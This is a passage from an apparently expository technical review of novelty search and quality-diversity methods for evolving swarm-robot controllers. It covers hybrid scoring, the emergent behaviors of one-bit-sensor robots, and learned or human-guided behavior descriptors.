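
Hybrid methods keep some pressure toward the goal. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen tried two on the charging task.

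Progressive minimal criteria novelty search gives a controller its novelty score if its fitness reaches a threshold, and zero if it does not. The threshold starts at the lowest possible fitness and never falls. In each generation it moves part of the way toward v, the population's median fitness:

new threshold = old threshold + S × max(0, v − old threshold)

They set S to 0.25. If the threshold is 0.2 and the median is 0.6, the new threshold is 0.3.

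The second method is a weighted sum. It rescales fitness and novelty to run from 0 to 1 within the current population and combines them:

score = (1 − w) × fitness + w × novelty

They chose w = 0.75. A controller with fitness 1 and novelty 0.3 then scores 0.475, while one with fitness 0.2 and novelty 0.9 scores 0.725. At w = 0.5, the first controller scores higher, with 0.65 against 0.55.

Both hybrids did significantly better than pure novelty search with the four-number descriptor, but all three reached similar scores with the two-number descriptor. The hybrids found the same broad range of behaviors as pure novelty search but focused more of the search on behaviors in which many robots survived.

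In the 2015 maze study, however, Gomes and colleagues found that the threshold method, progressive minimal criteria, generally offered little over pure novelty search and did worse in the most deceptive mazes. This makes sense because a threshold at the median eliminates low-scoring controllers, and the search must pass through such controllers to solve a deceptive task. The weighted sum with w = 0.75 was also little better than pure novelty search. The two best methods were the equally weighted sum and NSGA-II, a multi-objective algorithm that treats novelty and fitness as separate goals and prefers controllers that no other controller beats on both. NSGA-II explored more evenly than the weighted sum, and almost as evenly as pure novelty search.

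Researchers have since applied hybrids beyond robot controllers of this kind. *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a version that averages the two scores.

### Eight LEGO robots

In *Novelty and Objective-based Neuroevolution of a Physical Robot Swarm* (2017), Stonedahl, Stonedahl and colleagues tested simulator-evolved controllers on eight robots they built from LEGO kits. The robots had eight minutes to find eight targets in a U-shaped arena, and a robot that found a target stayed there. Each robot repeatedly measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in 12 directions, turned by the angle its neural network output, and drove 40 cm forward.

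The experiment consisted of 30 simulated NEAT runs each for novelty search and fitness-based search. The novelty descriptor recorded the mean and standard deviation of every robot's position across ten trials, sampled at ten-second intervals, for a total of roughly 1,500 numbers. At generation 35 there was no significant difference between the methods. By generation 120, fitness-based search was ahead, partly because novelty search had moved on from its good controllers to more complex ones that behaved differently but found fewer targets. Anyone who uses novelty search to solve a task therefore has to save the best controllers during the search.

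For the physical test, the team ran four controllers 32 times each on one layout of targets: the best controller from each search method, an unevolved network and a rule written by students. The controllers ranked in the same order as in simulation, with fitness-based search first, followed by novelty search, the students' rule and the unevolved network. The gap between the two evolved controllers was significant (p < 0.03), but the gap between novelty search and the students' rule was not. Because the test used only one controller per method, it is better evidence that the simulator was realistic than that one search method is better than the other.

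The winning network had a single connection, so it chose every turn from one of its 12 distance readings. The best network from novelty search had three connections. Stonedahl and colleagues concluded that the task was easier than they had expected and mostly free of deception. In the 2013 gathering experiment, fitness-based search only tied with the best novelty descriptor, though they cited it as an earlier win for fitness-based search.

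### Predators and prey

Novelty search has a different drawback when the opponent is also evolving. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014), Gomes, Mariano and Christensen evolved one predator and one prey in separate populations, so this was not a swarm task. The predator won if it touched the prey within 100 seconds. To compare the methods fairly, they replayed the best controllers from each run against the best opponents from all runs.

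| How each side was selected | Predator's best score | Prey's best score | Predator's spread | Prey's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for both | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Novelty for both | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Novelty for predator, fitness for prey | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Fitness for predator, novelty for prey | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Progressive minimal criteria for both | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

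The best score is the share of contests won. Spread measures how evenly a search covered the types of behavior that included good solutions, and higher values mean more even coverage.

No novelty method produced better prey than selecting for fitness alone, and using novelty for both predator and prey gave the worst results for each. With neither side under pressure to win, both spent too much effort on weak behaviors. But in 23 of 30 runs, selecting for fitness alone settled on the same style of hunting, in which the predator drives forward until it sees the prey and then chases it at full speed. Novelty search also found predators that parked beside a wall and rushed out when the prey came past. These ambushers were about as successful, yet only one of the 30 fitness-based runs explored ambushes.

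### Does novelty search breed more adaptable controllers?

Some researchers say novelty search also improves evolvability, a controller's capacity to produce varied behavior when mutated. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues measured evolvability in a maze and on a simulated arm that pushes a ball. They generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each controller, divided behavior space into 2,500 cells, and recorded how many cells the offspring reached and how evenly they were spread across them. Both measures stayed high for 1,000 generations under novelty search and were lower under fitness-based and random selection.

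Their explanation is that what counts as novel keeps changing. A region of behaviors stops being novel once the population has filled it, so the lineages that survive are those whose offspring behave very differently from their parents. To test this, they replaced the population with random controllers partway through a run and froze the set of behaviors used to compute novelty. Evolvability collapsed and stayed low. When they replaced the population but let the set keep changing, evolvability recovered quickly.

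In earlier studies of a walking robot and of mazes with narrow corridors, by contrast, novelty search produced less evolvable controllers than fitness did. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that solutions in those tasks were too fragile. If most mutations make the robot fall over or hit a wall, few offspring reach anywhere new, and a good controller may lose its place in the population before any of its offspring do. None of this work involved swarms, but simple swarms may resemble the fragile cases, because Mattson and Brown found that interesting controllers are rare and bunched together.

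A high mutation rate is no substitute for evolvability. In the 2015 maze study, novelty search explored less evenly as the mutation rate rose.

### When novelty search has the advantage

On this evidence, novelty search does better than searching for a goal when the fitness score is deceptive and the descriptor separates the intermediate steps that lead to a solution. The hard maze and the charging task with two numbers meet both conditions. Gathering and the LEGO search were not deceptive, and there novelty search tied or lost. Lehman and Stanley explicitly warn against taking the title *Abandoning Objectives* to mean that novelty search is the better method overall.

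Novelty search can fail even on a deceptive task if the behavior space is unsuitable. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander outside it. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because every new spot outside the walls counted as novel behavior. Fitness-based search solved it in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different, so a failure of novelty search is no reason to expect fitness-based search to work.

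Even on the charging task, where novelty search clearly won, its advantage was reliability. The best controllers from both methods behaved in similar ways, and a third of the fitness-based runs came close to the maximum. Running fitness-based evolution five times and keeping the best result would have given about an 87% chance of getting one of those runs. That takes five times the computing, but it is a simple alternative when nobody knows which descriptor to use. Researchers may also not know beforehand whether a task is deceptive, as Stonedahl and colleagues had no reason to suspect that theirs was easy.

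A search can also get around deception while keeping the objective. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the score in a maze into the rewards earned in each section of the floor and picks parents by lexicase selection, which filters candidates on one part of the score after another in random order. A controller can then be selected for being the best in one section, even if its total score is poor. On maze tasks, this method outperformed MAP-Elites when the score had 16 or 64 parts. It still requires knowledge of the task, because dividing the floor into sections uses much the same knowledge as choosing final position as the descriptor.

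No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly compared the two approaches on a swarm task, so the direct evidence still comes mainly from simulations of a few robots more than a decade ago, plus the LEGO study. Recent work on designing swarms for a task often uses fitness. *SwarmCoDe* (2026) searches for the highest-performing team of robots within an $8,000 budget and maintains variety by dividing the population into species. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* uses fitness to evolve the connection weights of a very small network with a fixed structure. Research on novelty search itself has moved toward hybrids, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) gives the usual reason, that novelty alone is not enough to distinguish useful behaviors from useless ones.

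That objection is weaker when the aim is to find out what a swarm can do. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), Mattson and colleagues use novelty as the only score because they have no task for a controller to succeed or fail at.

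## What robots with one binary sensor can do together

Brown and colleagues had already searched this way in 2016, and as far as they knew, they were the first to use novelty search to explore without a task in mind. They chose the robot of Gauci and colleagues, whose controller consists of four wheel speeds and which was best known for gathering.

### How one bit gathers a swarm

Under the 2014 controller, the center of a reversing robot's circle is always directly to its left. When the robot sees another and spins clockwise, its left side turns toward the other robot, which moves the center of the circle toward that robot too.

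The spin lasts longer when the other robot is closer, because a closer robot fills more of the view. This happens even though the sensor does not measure distance. If the other robot stands still 50 cm from the center of the moving robot's circle, the first sighting makes the moving robot turn through about 9 degrees and brings the center about 2 cm closer to the other robot. The tenth sighting brings it about 5 cm closer.

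In a larger group, most robots quickly form small clusters, which then drift toward one another. Gauci and colleagues compare the drift to convection. If a robot on the edge of a cluster sees no other cluster while it spins, it will often reverse to another part of the edge, where it may see one. As more robots do this, the whole cluster shifts. In a typical trial, 40 physical robots had formed two clusters after 180 seconds. The clusters touched after 360 seconds and had merged by 540. All 40 robots formed a single cluster in 27 of the 30 trials. In the worst trial, two clusters of 25 and 15 robots remained when the trial ended at 900 seconds. They merged about three minutes after the team restarted the robots.

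In simulation, the controller gathered every group of 100 to 1,000 robots in 1,000 runs. With 100 robots, it still worked when the sensor missed some robots and reported others that were not there, as long as the two error rates added up to less than about 0.6.

Sensing range is more of a constraint. Gauci and colleagues proved that no controller can guarantee gathering if the range is limited, even if every robot starts within range of another. For example, suppose robots spin until they see another robot and then drive toward it. A robot can lose its only neighbor if that neighbor sees a third robot first and drives away. In simulations with 100 robots, cutting the range to 30% of the longest possible starting distance made almost no difference, but at 10% the robots ended up nearly as spread out as if they had never moved. Memory is less important. Gauci, Chen and colleagues found in an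 earlier version of the work, *Evolving aggregation behaviours in multi-robot systems with binary sensors*, that controllers with and without memory could gather simulated robots without error if the range was long enough.

### A sensor with three readings

In *Evolving and Controlling Perimeter, Rendezvous, and Foraging Behaviors*, Johnson and Brown (2015) gave the robot a sensor that distinguishes between nothing, another robot and an object, so its controller has six numbers. They evolved controllers for particular tasks in simulation.

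In one task, Johnson and Brown wanted the robots to gather at a fixed target, so they scored controllers by how close the robots got to it. Every search from a neutral starting point instead produced a controller that made the robots form a ring around the target. One was [1, 0.37, 1, 1, −1, 0.83], where the last two speeds apply when the robot sees the target. The robot curves right when it sees nothing and turns sharply left when it sees the target, which would keep the target just off to its right as it circles. To get the robots to gather, Johnson and Brown had to start the search from the 2014 controller. The search left that controller's four speeds almost unchanged and added a rule to drive nearly straight at the target.

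The robots evolved for foraging circle loose objects and nudge them together. The sensor gives the same reading for a loose object and a fixed target, so when the arena contained a target, the robots piled the objects around it. Moving the target moved the ring, cluster or pile, so an operator can steer robots that cannot receive messages.

### The search without a task

Brown and colleagues returned to the binary sensor but did not use a fitness score. They used NEAT to evolve controllers for 30 simulated robots over 100 generations of 100 controllers each, and measured novelty from the 15 nearest neighbors in the space of their five hand-written features. The most novel controllers carried over unchanged between generations, so the archive held 8,020 entries instead of 10,000.

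Watching all 8,020 simulations was impractical, so Brown and colleagues grouped the entries and watched one representative of each group. They first used t-SNE to reduce the five features to two, producing a flat map on which entries with similar features lie close together. They did this because clustering on the original five features tended to split single behaviors into several groups, and because a flat map is easier to inspect. However, t-SNE preserves distances between separate groups much less reliably than it keeps neighbors together, and clustering methods use those distances too.

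### What the robots did

Brown and colleagues named six behaviors, of which they considered five emergent.

In **cyclic pursuit**, robots form an evenly spaced, rotating ring. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) gives a rule that can produce one: each robot steers left if its sensor detects another robot, and right if it does not. Each robot curves right until the one ahead comes into view, then left until it disappears, which keeps the robot ahead at the edge of its view. In an evenly spaced ring of 30 robots driving clockwise, the next robot is always 6 degrees to the right of straight ahead, so every robot can follow the rule at the same time. This explains how a ring can last, but according to *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024), researchers have not yet fully worked out when one will form.

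**Milling** is a looser version of cyclic pursuit, in which the robots chase each other around without forming a clean circle. Ants and fish also mill. In a well-known model of animal groups by Iain Couzin and colleagues, milling arises when each animal responds to the positions and velocities of its neighbors, so Brown and colleagues found it remarkable that one bit of sensor information was enough. They did not work out what sustains milling, and milling controllers from a later, unrefined simulator failed on physical robots. *Simulate Less, Expect More* and *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* use "milling" for a rotating circle, which Brown and colleagues would probably call cyclic pursuit.

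**Aggregation** is the gathering behavior that Gauci and colleagues had already found.

**Dispersal** is the opposite, with the robots spiraling away from each other. In *Spatial Coverage Without Computation*, Özdemir, Gauci and colleagues (2019) noted that nobody had analyzed this behavior further. They evolved a controller for spreading out, approximately [0.72, 0.41, −1, −0.91]. With nothing ahead, the robot drives forward around a tight circle with a radius of 9.4 cm. When it sees another robot, it backs away at almost full speed along a wider arc, with a radius of 56.5 cm. Because the radii differ, each sighting takes the robot off the circle it was driving around. With equal radii, it would only move back and forth along that circle.

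In 1,000 simulations with 25 robots in a square arena divided into 25 cells, this controller left robots in 76.0% of the cells on average. An optimized random walk reached 60.8%, even though it needs some computation. The robots tended to end up along the edges and especially in the corners, although they could not detect the walls. In 20 trials with 25 physical robots, performance was moderately lower than in simulation.

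**Wall following** depends heavily on the arena. The robots spread out to the boundary and slide along it, which is possible because the simulated walls have no friction. Brown and colleagues concede that one could call this a circle too big for the arena, but they count it as a separate behavior because the environment is part of the discovery problem. Circles that big are easy to produce, since for a robot with the e-puck's dimensions, any two forward wheel speeds that differ by less than about 3% give a radius of more than half the arena's width.

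In the behavior the researchers called **Random**, each robot drives in its own circle and the group never forms a pattern, so they did not count it as emergent.

### How the number of clusters changes the list

Brown and colleagues grouped the map's entries in two ways. K-medoids picks k entries, called medoids, and assigns every other entry to the nearest one. It chooses the medoids to keep the total distance between entries and their medoids small. Single-link hierarchical clustering starts with each entry in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, until k clusters remain.

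Neither method determines the number of behaviors, so Brown and colleagues tried every k from 2 to 10 and labeled the representatives by eye. There are nine possible labels, counting the clockwise and counterclockwise versions of cyclic pursuit, wall following and milling separately. The table shows how many different labels the representatives received at several values of k.

| Clusters (k) | Labels found with k-medoids | Labels found with hierarchical clustering |
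|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |

K-medoids found more behaviors because it divided the map into roughly equal pieces, which spread its representatives out. Hierarchical clustering separated small islands first, and many of these were versions of cyclic pursuit with different speeds and radii. At k = 10, eight of its ten representatives shared two labels, and it failed to find milling. Hierarchical clustering may still be more useful to someone choosing a ring for a particular job, because it shows differences in speed and radius that k-medoids mostly hides.

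Increasing the number of clusters, k, does not always reveal more behaviors. When k rose from 4 to 5, k-medoids found three labels instead of four, because two of the labels now had two representatives each. No value of k returned all nine labels. A missing label matters little if it is the mirror image of one that was found, since, as Gauci and colleagues note, swapping the left and right wheel speeds produces the same behavior in mirror image.

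Missing a rare behavior is more serious. At k = 10, someone watches ten simulations out of 8,020, so a behavior that only a few dozen controllers produce would probably be left off the list even though the archive contains it. The "taxonomy" of six behaviors therefore depends on the features, the t-SNE map, the clustering method, the range of k and the judgment of the people watching. Brown and colleagues suggest using human feedback and machine learning to improve on their features.

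### Which behaviors were new

The 2016 paper describes wall following, dispersal and milling as previously unknown for robots with a single binary sensor. The 2023 paper by Mattson and Brown credits the earlier study, which Brown led, with discovering only milling.

The claims that dispersal and wall following were new are open to doubt. Gauci and colleagues had already found controllers that drove robots apart in their grid search. They treated these as failures at gathering and did not study them as a behavior, and in an arena without walls, robots can drift apart without reacting to each other. Özdemir and colleagues, who include Gauci, nevertheless list dispersal among the behaviors that the 2016 search discovered. Wall following is new if a wide circle cut off by a wall counts as a separate behavior. The claim for milling is the strongest of the three, because milling doesn't depend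 on a wall and is not simply the reverse of a known behavior.

### Patterns missing from the list

Even by the narrower count, the search of a controller space with only four dimensions found a group behavior that nobody had shown to be possible with one bit of sensing. It is less clear how much novelty search contributed, because Brown and colleagues did not compare it with random sampling.

The list is also unlikely to be complete. The archive holds about 4% as many controllers as the 2014 grid, and all of the archive's controllers were tested with 30 robots in one arena. Brown and colleagues left open how the number of robots and the size and shape of the arena would change the results. In 2025, Mattson and colleagues found the same five emergent behaviors in an unrefined simulator. This suggests the five are easy to find in simulations of this kind, but both searches could have missed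 the same rare behaviors.

Some lasting patterns are not on the list. Steinberg and Solovey describe a ring of robots facing outward with one more robot in the middle, all running a controller of the same type as the 2014 one. The outer robots see no other robots and try to reverse, but their neighbors block them. The middle robot always sees another robot, so it spins forever. They simulated rings of 6 to 11 robots, shifting and turning each robot slightly at the start. They also tested versions with uneven wheel speeds and with robots that could push each other when they collided. In every setting, some swarms failed to gather, and failures generally became more common as the number of robots grew. A search that tries only a few random starting positions for each controller is unlikely to find this arrangement.

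## Learned measures of similarity and human labels

In 2023, Mattson and Brown followed Brown and colleagues' suggestion and replaced the five hand-written features with a neural network that turns a picture of a run into five numbers. They used a person's labels to adjust which runs the network places close together. Novelty search can use these numbers just as it uses a hand-written descriptor.

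### Training a network to compare runs

Each of their simulations ran 24 robots for 1,200 steps in a frictionless square arena 50 robot lengths on a side. The network's input was a 50 × 50 pixel grayscale image of the robots' paths over the last 160 steps.

Training began without labels, using contrastive learning, in which a network learns by comparing examples. Each comparison involves three images, called a triplet. The anchor, a, shows a run of a randomly chosen controller. The positive, p, is an altered copy of the anchor, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees and cropped to between 60% and 100% of its width and height. The negative, n, shows a run of another random controller. The triplet loss measures how badly the network has placed the three:

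L = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0)

The letters stand for the network's outputs, except for m, which is a margin that the experimenter sets. Suppose m is 1 and the anchor shows a ring. If the rotated ring lies 0.8 away and a picture of a cluster lies 0.5 away, the loss is 1.3, and training changes the network's weights to reduce it. If the distances become 0.3 and 0.9, the rotated ring is closer than the cluster, but the loss is still 0.4 because the gap is smaller than the margin. At 0.3 and 1.5 the loss is 0, and this triplet no longer changes the weights.

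Choosing the alterations means deciding which differences between pictures don't matter. Rotating the copies teaches the network to ignore which way a pattern faces, which is sensible for a catalog of patterns but less so if the arena has a road on one side. Cropping is riskier because it can cut off a robot that has strayed to the edge, and training then teaches the network to represent the pictures with and without that robot more similarly.

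The negatives are also imperfect. Mattson and Brown labeled 1,000 random controllers and put 77.7% in the Random class because they produced no interesting group behavior. Two controllers picked at random would therefore both be Random about 60% of the time, and the loss would push them apart even though a person would give them the same label.

Human labels correct this. A person looks at the images from a small fraction of the runs and assigns each run to an existing class or a new one. Any two runs in the same class can then serve as anchor and positive, with any run from another class as the negative. Thirty labeled runs in three equal classes give 30 × 9 × 20 = 5,400 triplets. If the person judged triplets directly and each run appeared only once, the same 30 runs would give only ten.

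### How much the labels helped

To test the embedding, Mattson and Brown held back 200 labeled runs and formed every possible triplet with two runs from one class and one from another. The embedding counted as correct on a triplet if it placed the two runs from the same class closer together, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Descriptor | Accuracy, one sensor | Accuracy, two sensors |
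|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 69.13% | 61.37% |
| Five hand-written features | 84.65% | 67.52% |
| Network trained without labels | 86.51% | 72.11% |
| Network trained with labels and a filter | 88.09% | 74.33% |

More than half of the improvement over the hand-written features came before anyone labeled a run. The last step added 1.6 points with one sensor and 2.2 with two, but it combined the labels with a filter on the training data, so the labels' own contribution is unknown. The test also measures agreement with human classes, which the labels train the network to achieve. Even so, with two sensors the best embedding got about a quarter of the triplets wrong.

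The second test examined whether a better embedding leads to more discoveries. Mattson and Brown ran novelty search for 100 generations of 100 controllers, then used k-medoids to pick 12 representatives for the one-sensor robot and 16 for the two-sensor robot. They compared these representatives with batches of 12 or 16 controllers chosen at random. The table gives the average number of distinct classes among the representatives, and how many of the 16 showed each of two new behaviors.

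| Method | Classes, one sensor | Classes, two sensors | Nested cycles | Concave path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random sampling with filter | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Hand-written features | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Hand-written features with filter | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Learned embedding | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

These counts include Random as a class, so the maximum is six with one sensor and eight with two. The learned embedding hardly improved on the hand-written features for the one-sensor robot, which those features were designed for. Its advantage of one class on the two-sensor robot is more interesting, because nobody had designed features for that robot.

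Both gains are uncertain. The search results are averages over the last ten generations, whose archives are almost identical, and Mattson and Brown report no spread between separate searches. The comparison with random sampling also favors novelty search. A person watches the same number of runs under both methods, but the searches had simulated about 10,000 controllers before selecting which ones to show. Clustering 10,000 random controllers in the same embedding would have been a better test of what novelty search adds.

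### Two new behaviors

The second robot has an extra one-bit sensor mounted at an angle to the first, so its controller has eight wheel speeds, and the search also chooses the angle. Ten possible angles increase the grid from 38 billion controllers to about 378 billion, though the paper prints a figure ten times larger. The robot can do everything the one-sensor robot can, because a controller can ignore the second sensor.

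In a nested cycle, the swarm forms two rotating layers. The robots in the outer ring react only to their forward sensors and keep the others in the middle. The inner robots use both sensors and circle more tightly. One controller that produces this behavior is [0.8, 0.5, 0.6, −0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.2, 0.5], with the second sensor at 60 degrees to the first.

In a concave path, the robots follow one another around a closed loop that bends inward in places. A robot turns inward when only its forward sensor detects another robot, and outward when both sensors do. The robot keeps driving forward as it switches between these turns, which produces a wavy loop.

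Mattson and Brown believe both behaviors were previously unknown for computation-free robots, but finding them did not require a learned embedding. Ten random batches of 16 controllers contained two nested cycles and one concave path. The learned method never returned a concave path, although the hand-written features sometimes did. The learned method's archive may have contained a concave path that was not among the 16 representatives, or its search may never have reached one. Mattson and Brown accept that current methods probably miss other behaviors.

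### A filter for uninteresting controllers

Simulating controllers that do nothing much wastes time and fills the training data with Random runs. Mattson and Brown therefore score each controller [a, b, c, d] before simulating it, using five quantities:

- The largest wheel speed, ignoring its sign, with a threshold of 0.4.
- The length of the controller as a vector, √(a² + b² + c² + d²), with a threshold of 0.65.
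- |a + b| + |c + d|, which is small if the robots only spin on the spot, with a threshold of 0.5.
- The distance to [a, b, −a, −b], which is small if a robot retraces its path when it sees another, with a threshold of 0.2.
- The distance to [a, b, a, b], which is small if robots ignore each other, with a threshold of 0.3.

Each quantity above its threshold adds to the controller's total, and each one below subtracts 5 points. The filter discards controllers with a total below 4.

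The filter reportedly reduced the share of uninteresting controllers in random samples of one-sensor controllers from 77.7% to 40.1%. But the paper's appendix describes a much weaker filter. Out of 1,000 labeled controllers, it removed 230 of the 777 labeled Random and 12 of the 223 that produced emergent behavior. That would leave 547 Random controllers out of 758, or 72%. The experiments may have used a stricter version, which could have discarded a larger share of the emergent controllers.

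The filter was less useful with two sensors. Random batches of 16 contained 9.2 Random runs on average with the filter and 7.2 without it. The concave path appeared only under the two methods that did not use the filter. It appeared too rarely to show that the filter excluded it, but a rule based on what usually looks dull could easily do so.

Mattson and Brown's example of a wall-following controller, [1, 0.9, 1, 1], scores close to the filter's cutoff. It fails the last test because the robots barely react to each other, and its total is about 4.6 only because the robots are fast. The slightly slower controller [0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9] totals about 3.6, so the filter would discard it.

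All 12 of the lost controllers belonged to classes that other controllers still represented, so losing them removed no pattern from a list of possible patterns. But a safety analyst would need to see controllers that the filter is designed to remove. Robots that ignore each other may collide or wander off one by one, and robots that spin on the spot may block a passage. The Random class hides more such controllers, because *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* includes in it runs in which robots crash into walls or don't move. An analyst would want to divide that class further instead of shrinking it.

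### Learning the descriptor during the search

Mattson and Brown trained their network on random controllers before the search began. They acknowledge that this assumes the random sample reflects the true range of behaviors, which becomes less likely as the controller space grows. Other methods avoid this assumption by retraining as the search finds new behaviors.

Most of these methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It can rebuild the input well only if those numbers capture the main differences between inputs, so they can serve as a descriptor. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) present AURORA, which alternates between searching with the current descriptor and retraining the autoencoder on everything in the archive. Each retraining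 changes how the autoencoder maps inputs to descriptors, so AURORA then recomputes every stored descriptor. It retrains less often as the search goes on, at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, because the archive changes most at the start.

A new controller enters the archive only if it is far enough from its nearest neighbor. AURORA raises this minimum distance when the archive grows beyond a target size and lowers it when the archive is too small. It periodically empties the archive and tests the controllers again under the current rule, and some are not readmitted. Anyone who needs a record of every controller evaluated would have to keep a separate log.

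Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on single robots in three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each variant. AURORA filled nearly as much of the hand-written behavior space as a search that used the hand-written descriptor. For a six-legged robot, the hand-written descriptor was the final position, while AURORA used an overhead picture that also showed the robot's posture. In some runs, AURORA found ways for the robot to roll onto its back, which the final position does not capture.

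The learned descriptor needed more than two numbers to pick up this extra variety. In the maze task, a two-number version sometimes placed runs far apart even though the robots had finished close together. When Grillotti and Cully retrained the autoencoder from scratch on the same archive, the map became more orderly, so the distortion came partly from the order in which the search had found solutions.

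The autoencoder's errors can also guide the search, because a run that it reconstructs poorly is probably unlike those it was trained on. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) select controllers for both novelty and this error, which they call surprise. But when Grillotti and Cully used surprise alone to choose parents for the six-legged robot, coverage fell after 5,000 iterations, perhaps because the archive filled with outliers that harmed the autoencoder's training.

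*AutoQD* describes a controller without an autoencoder, using how often the robot visits each combination of state and action and giving less weight to later steps. This resembles Gomes and Christensen's combined state count, but *AutoQD* treats nearby states as partly alike, so two runs can be similar without sharing any exact state. The method turns these visit patterns into a long list of numbers and keeps the few directions in which they vary most, giving more weight to better-performing controllers.

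On six simulated control tasks, *AutoQD* beat a search that used hand-written descriptors, even when those descriptors defined the score. AURORA did worse than the hand-written descriptors on five of the six, so its earlier success does not carry over to every task. Automatic descriptors can also favor trivial variety. On one task, *AutoQD* collected many ways for a running robot to slide slowly forward. On another, it focused on a walking robot's feet and missed gaits in which the robot lifts its whole leg.

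*Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) also learns the cells of the archive. Its autoencoder has a limited list of codes, and each code becomes a cell for MAP-Elites to fill. The method trains first on random controllers and updates the codes during the search.

All of these results concern single agents. For a swarm, *AutoQD* would need a state description that does not depend on the order in which the robots are listed. An image of unlabeled robots already meets this requirement.

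### Asking people which runs are more alike

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines retraining with human judgment. An evaluator looks at three solutions and chooses which of the last two is more like the first. The triplet loss then adjusts a projection that reduces each solution to two numbers. Nobody has to name or define a class. Evaluators give judgments at the start of the search and again after 10%, 25% and 50% of its iterations, so the later judgments cover the better solutions found by then.

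In a test with a simulated robot arm, the aim was to reach as many positions as possible. The table shows the share of positions reached at any time during the search, averaged over 20 runs.

| Source of the descriptor | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Best version of AURORA | 63.2% |
| 1,000 judgments, all collected before the search | 62.7% |
| 1,000 judgments, spread over the search | 77.3% |
| True hand position | 79.5% |

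The timing of the judgments made the difference here, since collecting them only on random solutions worked no better than AURORA. Mattson and Brown also took their labels from random controllers, so asking for more labels during the search might have helped them.

The "human" judgments in this test came from a program that compared true hand positions, so the result shows that the method can recover a measure the evaluator already uses. When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the answers at random, it made no significant difference. With 20% reversed, the method still beat the version that collected perfect answers in advance. Random errors are easier to overcome than an oversight all evaluators share, though, because they don't all skew the measure in the same direction.

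An image-generation experiment used real human data indirectly, through a model trained on people's judgments of image similarity. In a blind comparison, the resulting sets of images were judged more diverse than the baseline's in 66.7% of responses and less diverse in 24.8%. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise found that descriptors learned from human answers matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone.

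### Pretrained models and molecular swarms

Another way to avoid writing formulas is to use a network already trained on a huge collection of other images. *Semantic analysis of behavior in a DNA-functionalized molecular swarm* (Bachard, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text. The swarm consists of microtubules, tiny protein filaments that molecular motors push across a glass surface. DNA strands on the filaments stick together and make neighbors line up. Heat weakens these bonds, so temperature controls how strongly the filaments swarm.

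The team simulated the filaments at nine temperatures for 500 frames each and cut every frame into nine parts, which gave 40,500 images. CLIP turned each image into a list of numbers. An algorithm then looked for 12 basic components, or "semantic atoms", that could be combined a few at a time to approximate any image's list. One atom was active mostly at around 325 kelvin, where the filaments moved separately, and another mostly at temperatures where they swarmed.

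The atoms matched behaviors that Bachard and colleagues had listed in advance, which is evidence that a general model can recognize expected behavior in unfamiliar images without retraining. The researchers did not run a novelty search or report a new behavior. The swarming atom also became active at very high temperatures, where the simulation no longer obeyed physical laws. An embedding that places a real swarm close to a simulator error could mislead a search.

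### Do labels only teach what people already recognize?

Mattson and Brown argue that human labels can be used in a search for unknown behavior. The person does not have to know beforehand which behaviors are possible, because anyone who sees an unfamiliar pattern can start a new class. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a study of automated searches for new sounds, notes that supervised descriptors in general can inherit biases from their training data.

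The reply is correct but incomplete. Their labeled embedding returned nested cycles more often than any other method, while the hand-written features without the filter never did. But a person can create a class only for a behavior that appears in the sample. If one controller in 160 produces a concave path, someone who labels 200 random runs has about a 29% chance of seeing none. Even if one appears, the person must notice the difference in a 50 × 50 picture.

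Labels can make an unknown behavior harder to find. Training moves runs with the same label closer together in the embedding, and novelty search gives little reward for small distances. This does little harm when the class is a ring. But members of the class Random may share only the lack of a name, so training would place an unusual pattern that the labeler overlooked close to uninteresting ones. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* reports a later test that is consistent with this concern. In a simulator adjusted to match real robots, an embedding trained without labels led to the discovery of dispersal, while the 2023 method did not, though other differences between the methods could explain the result.

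The danger depends on which labels people give. An analyst could leave Random runs unlabeled, so that training does not pull them together, and instead label examples of known hazards, such as one robot leaving the group. That would make the embedding more sensitive to those hazards, provided the image crops used in training don't exclude the departing robot.

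## People steering the search, and artificial-life systems

In interactive evolution, a program displays perhaps a dozen candidates, a person picks the ones worth breeding, and the program crosses and mutates them to produce the next set. Nobody has to define a fitness score or a behavior descriptor, and the person can pursue surprising results.

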